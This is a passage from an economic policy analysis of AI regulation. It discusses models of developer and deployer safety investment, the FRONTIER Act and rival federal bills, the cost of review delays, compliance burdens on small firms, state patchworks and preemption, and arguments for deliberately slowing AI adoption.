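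The last row shows their more hopeful result. Both companies gain when each invests more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so. Requiring a minimum from both solves the problem. This could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The model is not based on data, and its result depends on two assumptions. The first is that customers pay for safety. Otherwise, the developer would invest nothing in it without rules, leaving no investment for rules to reduce. The second is that the deployer can replace the developer's safety work. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since a hospital can test and restrict it. It is much less plausible for an AI model that can help design a weapon, because a hospital using it can do nothing about its other users.

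The study is not evidence that the three state laws backfire, because they put their duties on developers, or that they work, because they don't set a minimum level of safety. In the model, a developer's published framework would help only if it were a promise the company could not easily weaken, but SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change.

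Laufer and colleagues' study is a better argument against regulating only the companies that use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that developers cannot manage the risks alone and that the industries applying AI need as much attention. Laufer and colleagues' results support regulating both. If Congress blocked the state laws on developers without replacing them, and left the rules for hospitals and banks in place, it would create the arrangement they warn about.

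## AI rules that delay release or reach small firms

The state laws on frontier developers let a company release a model without anyone's approval. Other rules and proposals could slow AI for longer, because they delay new models or apply to the many small firms that build on AI, and a few are intended to slow it.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, based on their June draft. Under the Act, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to check developers, and developers would not have to apply for permission. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers of company, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

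| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model by release; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Keep a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

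Under the state laws, a carmaker with large sales and a modest model could face the full duties. The spending test makes that less likely. But it would cover some young, well-funded laboratories that the states exempt, because $50 million over three years is far below the states' $500 million a year. A laboratory that spent billions and sold almost nothing would be exempt from both the framework and the audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper, but not lower them to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

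The official summary mentions no requirement that developers wait for the verifier's opinion before releasing a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so a developer could be delayed 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. If one release in 50 were delayed that long, the average delay across all releases would be under three days.

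The larger risk of delay comes from the verifiers' incentives. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has assessed prove too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but it loses nothing when a useful model comes out late. A sensible verifier would therefore demand more tests than the risk justifies, and a cautious developer might wait for its approval even though the law did not require it. The standard is also vague, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees this flexibility as an advantage because Congress would not be writing technical standards into law that soon go out of date.

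Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would cover, has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under this draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe as large as those California's law covers, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. It would also weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and users, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale, according to critics quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

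Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register without a licence, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The risk is therefore that evaluators are too lenient, rather than too cautious as verifiers might be under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would slow releases less, but its evaluators might also find fewer dangers. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that automate AI research.

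A third proposal could go further. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. If the government ran them and releases had to wait for the results, developers would in practice need government approval before releasing a model.

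### What a three-month review would cost

The effect of a mandatory review depends mostly on whether research can continue during it. Suppose the capability of the best models doubles every six months, and every new model needs a three-month review.

If the developer works on the next model during the review, the public's models stay three months behind the laboratory's best, which is a level effect. If the next round of research has to wait until the review ends, each doubling takes nine months instead of six, which is a growth effect.

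| | Time to double | Growth in public models after 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 6 months | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Research continues during review | 6 months | 45-fold | 2,896-fold |
| Research waits for review | 9 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |

If research continues during the delay, the public has about 70 per cent of the capability it would otherwise have, in both year 3 and year 6. If research waits, that share falls to a quarter after three years and a sixteenth after six.

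A waiting rule slows progress more when developers release smaller updates more often. If a developer reaches each doubling in three steps of two months and must wait three months after each step, a doubling takes 15 months, and three years yield only about a fivefold gain. Requiring review of every update would therefore slow progress much more than requiring review only of large jumps in capability.

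A review that barred a company from using its new model internally would delay research, because developers use their models to help build the next ones. Even a review that allowed internal use could delay research, because the engineers who answer the reviewers' questions may be the ones who would design the next model, and a company that cannot sell a finished model has less money to train another. The review rule that caused the least lasting delay would therefore cover public release but not internal research, and would set a deadline for the reviewer. It would not, however, protect against a model that caused harm inside the laboratory, for example by escaping its controls.

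Delaying an AI model's release does not use up its patent term, as delaying a drug's does. If every developer has to wait three months, each model's replacement also arrives three months later. The loss is greater if competitors abroad do not have to wait. A model that would have led the market for six months might then lead for only three, and its developer would have half as long to recover the training cost.

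Stern found that the first medical device of a new kind spends the longest in review, which suggests that reviewers would be slowest with the most novel AI models. Nuclear construction shows the risk of changing requirements after an expensive project has begun. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids that problem, because a change to its size thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

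### Duties on everyone who builds on AI

A light requirement on many firms can cost more in total than a heavy one on a few. If ten frontier developers each spend $10 million a year on compliance, the total is $100 million. If 500,000 businesses that use AI tools each spend $20,000 on a yearly assessment, the total is $10 billion.

Because the $20,000 is a fixed cost, it can stop small firms from using AI that large firms would still adopt. Suppose a scheduling tool would save a medical clinic $15,000 a year. An independent clinic would lose money by adopting it, but a chain of 100 clinics would save $1.5 million and could write one assessment for all of them. Estimates for the EU's AI Act also put a small firm's first-year compliance costs above the cost of developing an average system.

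A law with unclear scope also imposes costs on firms it does not cover. If only a tenth of the 500,000 businesses are covered, their assessments cost $1 billion. But if all 500,000 first pay a lawyer $5,000 to find out whether the law applies to them, the legal advice costs $2.5 billion. A precise list of covered uses would save most of that legal expense without weakening any protection.

Colorado passed the best-known American law of this kind in 2024, requiring developers and users of certain AI systems to identify and reduce possible harms in advance. The Cato Institute reports that dozens of small firms and startups in the state complained, and that the governor worried about deterring the industry. These concerns were predictions, not measured losses, and legislators have since reduced the burden. Utah took a lighter approach, clarifying how existing law applies to AI and letting companies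 ask for temporary relief from particular rules while they test a product.

### When strict rules drive the provider out

Rules on small firms can also affect the company that supplies their AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice about cancellations, which costs the agency money. The provider and the agencies can all make it safer by collecting more training data. The provider invests first and negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency then decides how much data to add, and the agencies compete for customers.

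Competition pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot wins customers from rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its data helps every agency but its fees recover only part of the benefit.

In a simple example of the model, with invented numbers, ten agencies each save $30,000 a year by using the chatbot, before counting any safety costs. Accidents cost an agency $100,000 divided by the number of batches of safety data behind its chatbot. An agency's own batches cost $1,000 each. The provider's cost $500 but are less suited to travel questions, so the example counts the square root of their number, which makes 25 of them worth five of an agency's. The chatbot comes with the equivalent of one provider batch for free. The provider and each agency split the gain from their contract equally.

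| Minimum batches for each agency | Supplied by the provider | Added by each agency | Each agency's gain, before the fee | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | $15,000 | $63,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | $10,000 | $38,000 |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | $1,667 | −$3,667 |

Without a rule, each agency chooses ten batches, so a minimum of ten or fewer has no effect. A minimum of 20 halves the cost of accidents, and everyone still makes money. At 30, the provider would lose money and leave the market. The chatbot would still be worth offering, since the ten agencies together would gain $16,667 and the provider's safety work would cost $12,000. But the provider receives only half of the gain, and no single agency has a reason to pay more to keep it in business.

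A rule on the provider can achieve the same safety for less money. The provider would spend $49,500 to supply the equivalent of all ten batches itself, compared with the $62,000 that it and the agencies spend together without any rule. The agencies would make more profit and the provider less, though it would still earn $50,500. This is a good argument for placing general safety duties on the provider, whose work serves every customer, and limiting small firms' duties to matters that only they can control.

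Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule on the deployer makes the final product less safe, but Tsoy's model does not produce this effect. The two models differ in how the provider earns its return. In Tsoy's, an agency that must meet a minimum pays the provider more for safety data that it would otherwise collect itself, so the provider has no reason to cut back. Whether weak rules backfire therefore depends on how companies negotiate fees, which neither paper measures.

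The model also omits important factors, including catastrophic harm, differences between firms and the cost of audits. Adding a fixed audit fee would make small agencies drop the chatbot before large ones did, and the provider would lose the small agencies' payments sooner. But if there were competing providers, one provider's exit would do less harm.

### Different rules in every state

Critics of state AI laws argue that firms face conflicting rules across states. *AI regulation is coming to your state* (Hartley, 2026) reports that by March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, more than in all of 2024. California alone enacted 24 AI laws in 2024 and 2025. States define terms such as "chatbot" and "generative AI" differently, so a startup's customer service tool may be covered by one state's law but not another's. Hartley calls this complexity a subsidy to large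 companies, which already employ lawyers to deal with it.

The number of bills overstates the problem, because most bills fail. Of the more than 600 introduced in 2024, fewer than 100 became law, and the Cato Institute notes that some only ordered studies or banned fake pornography. California, New York and Illinois used nearly the same definitions in their frontier laws, so Hartley's claim that states did not consult one another describes those laws poorly. Some differences are appearing, though. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supports a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI wants the state to consider a requirement closer to Illinois's.

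A patchwork of state rules affects a small firm's sales most in small states. Suppose a firm sells $1 million a year nationwide at a 10 per cent profit margin, and meeting each state's rules costs $3,000. The firm would comply in a state with 12 per cent of its sales, where it makes $12,000 of profit, but stop selling in a state with 2 per cent, where it makes $2,000. Large states can therefore set the rules in practice, which the Cato Institute calls the "Sacramento Effect". If firms can meet every state's rules by building to California's, the patchwork costs little more than a single strict law. It becomes a real obstacle when one state requires something that another forbids.

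Congress could solve this by passing a law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed preemption for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The official summary of their July bill mentions no time limit.

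The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on how developers report, audit and disclose catastrophic risks, so it targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would leave states free to regulate how firms use AI, to protect children and to apply general laws. This is reasonable on safety grounds, but it would do little for Hartley's startup, because the bill would remove duplicate duties from a few of the world's richest companies and leave in place most of the state laws that reach small firms.

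Preemption can also make the rules hard to update. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would override the state frontier laws without letting Commerce set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to a new official, who could update the rules but also keep adding to them. LawAI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

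### Uncertainty from attempts to strike laws down

President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with burdensome rules. An executive order can't override a state law without Congress or a court, and the three frontier laws still stand. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law about seven months after the order. Still, legislators may narrow a law to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

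Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that the order may itself harm innovation, because firms no longer know which laws will survive. In one example, a product would earn $40,000 a year for five years before becoming obsolete, and complying with a state law costs $100,000 up front.

- If the law is certain to stand, launching now earns $200,000 minus $100,000, so the firm launches.
- If the law is certain to fall, the firm earns the full $200,000, so it launches.
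- If a court has an even chance of striking the law down in a year, launching now still earns $100,000. Waiting gives up the first $40,000 but saves the compliance cost half the time, for an average of $110,000. The firm waits.

The lawsuit delays the launch by a year, even though the firm would have launched at once under either outcome. But in this example, uncertainty delays the product only if compliance costs more than $80,000. If compliance cost $20,000, launching now would earn $180,000 and waiting only $150,000 on average, so the firm would launch without waiting. Uncertainty therefore does the most damage when one of the possible rules is expensive, which weakens the claim that uncertainty matters more than the rules themselves.

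Vinals Musquera and Brennen also draw on research that has little to do with AI laws, including studies of nanomedicine and uncertainty about monetary policy. Their general point is well supported, but nobody has measured how much investment the order has delayed. The effect would be smallest for the frontier laws, whose duties cost the companies they cover little, and largest for broad laws on hiring or lending software, which may require a firm to redesign a product.

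### Slowing AI on purpose

Some economists argue that slower adoption of AI could make people better off even though it lowers growth. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that is more productive than the one it replaces but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that adopted it cannot go back to the old technology. Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that the new technology is safe.

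Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is usually to adopt a possibly dangerous technology slowly at first and then faster, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose people start with a 20 per cent belief that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. The belief falls to 15 per cent after one year without a disaster, 8 per cent after three and 4 per cent after five. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Firms left alone adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, because the harms differ between industries.

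Their basic model assumes that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2025) considers harms that come to light only through use. In that case, adopting sooner reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger when firms can switch back. Gans's argument is persuasive for limited harms that a hospital can correct, such as bad medical advice. It is much less persuasive for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because discovering that harm through use could mean millions of deaths.

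Charles Jones of Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considers AI that could cause human extinction. In his basic example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year that people keep running it. They choose when to stop, and after that they keep what they have gained. The best time to stop is when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

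The right-hand side is 10 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10. Jones starts the left-hand side at 6, meaning that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Risk of extinction accepted |
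|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the one before | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| Half as much as the one before | 4.5 | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the one before | 2.4 | 1.3 times higher | 2% |

The answer ranges from 40 years to about two, depending on a question about human preferences that economists have not settled. It is just as sensitive to the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the 4.5 years in the second row would become 27. Jones also finds that people should accept far more risk if AI brings medical advances that let them live longer, because they would then be risking lives to lengthen lives rather than to increase consumption.

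Jones's model includes no way to make AI safer, so the only choice is to continue using it or stop. In a later paper, he estimated that in many cases a country should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. If such spending works, people could use AI for longer. Still, unlike growth studies, the model accounts for harm as well as growth, and a rule that lowers growth can be worth having if it prevents a large enough harm.

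Capability limits, such as those in California's SB 27, would put this kind of reasoning into law. Suppose that half of the progress behind a six-month doubling time comes from more computing power and half from better methods. A cap on computing power would then double the doubling time to a year, and three years would bring an eightfold gain instead of 64-fold. The slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Such a cap is meant to cause a lasting slowdown, so evidence that it reduces innovation would not count against it, and the objections concern whether it would make AI any safer.

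One objection is that a limit in one country delays the world only by the length of that country's lead. If American developers paused for a year while foreign rivals nine months behind kept working, the best model in the world would arrive nine months late and be foreign. Hartley expects state laws in general to have a milder version of this effect, holding back American companies while China advances. An international agreement would avoid the problem but would need inspections that no country has yet accepted. Capability is also hard to measure, and a limit on a proxy such as training computation would give developers a reason to improve whatever the limit does not count.

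Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, thinks AI leaders should find solutions themselves and not leave the matter to politicians. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and an agreement among rivals to slow down may break competition law, so companies that want to go slower might need a government to make it possible.

### Would an accident bring heavier rules?

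If a disaster would bring harsher rules, early safeguards could protect innovation by making one less likely. They are worth having for the sake of innovation alone if

cost of the safeguards < fall in the chance of an accident × cost of the rules that would follow

Suppose an accident would bring a licensing system that lowered AI output by 10 per cent. Safeguards that lower output by 0.02 per cent make up for that loss if they cut the chance of such an accident by 0.2 percentage points. Safeguards that lower it by 5 per cent would have to cut the chance by 50 points. Avoiding a licensing system is therefore a good reason for cheap reporting and testing duties but not for prior approval, which needs to be justified by the harm it prevents.

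Accidents have led to heavy rules before, as with thalidomide and Three Mile Island. Something similar may be happening with AI. Hashim notes that a summer of incidents has changed the politics since Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill.

The same cases are weaker evidence that early safeguards would have prevented the heavy rules. Congress tightened drug law even though the old law had kept thalidomide off the American market, and reactors already needed a licence before the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI accident abroad, or at a company that had followed every rule, could likewise lead countries with sensible safeguards to pass harsh laws.

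Hartley draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty and recommends waiting. He argues that today's AI is probably the least dangerous that will ever exist, so a few years' delay adds little risk and lets legislators learn which harms are real. This is a fair argument against detailed rules on ordinary uses, but it is weaker for frontier models, because legislators who wait without requiring incident reports learn mainly from the accidents that become public.
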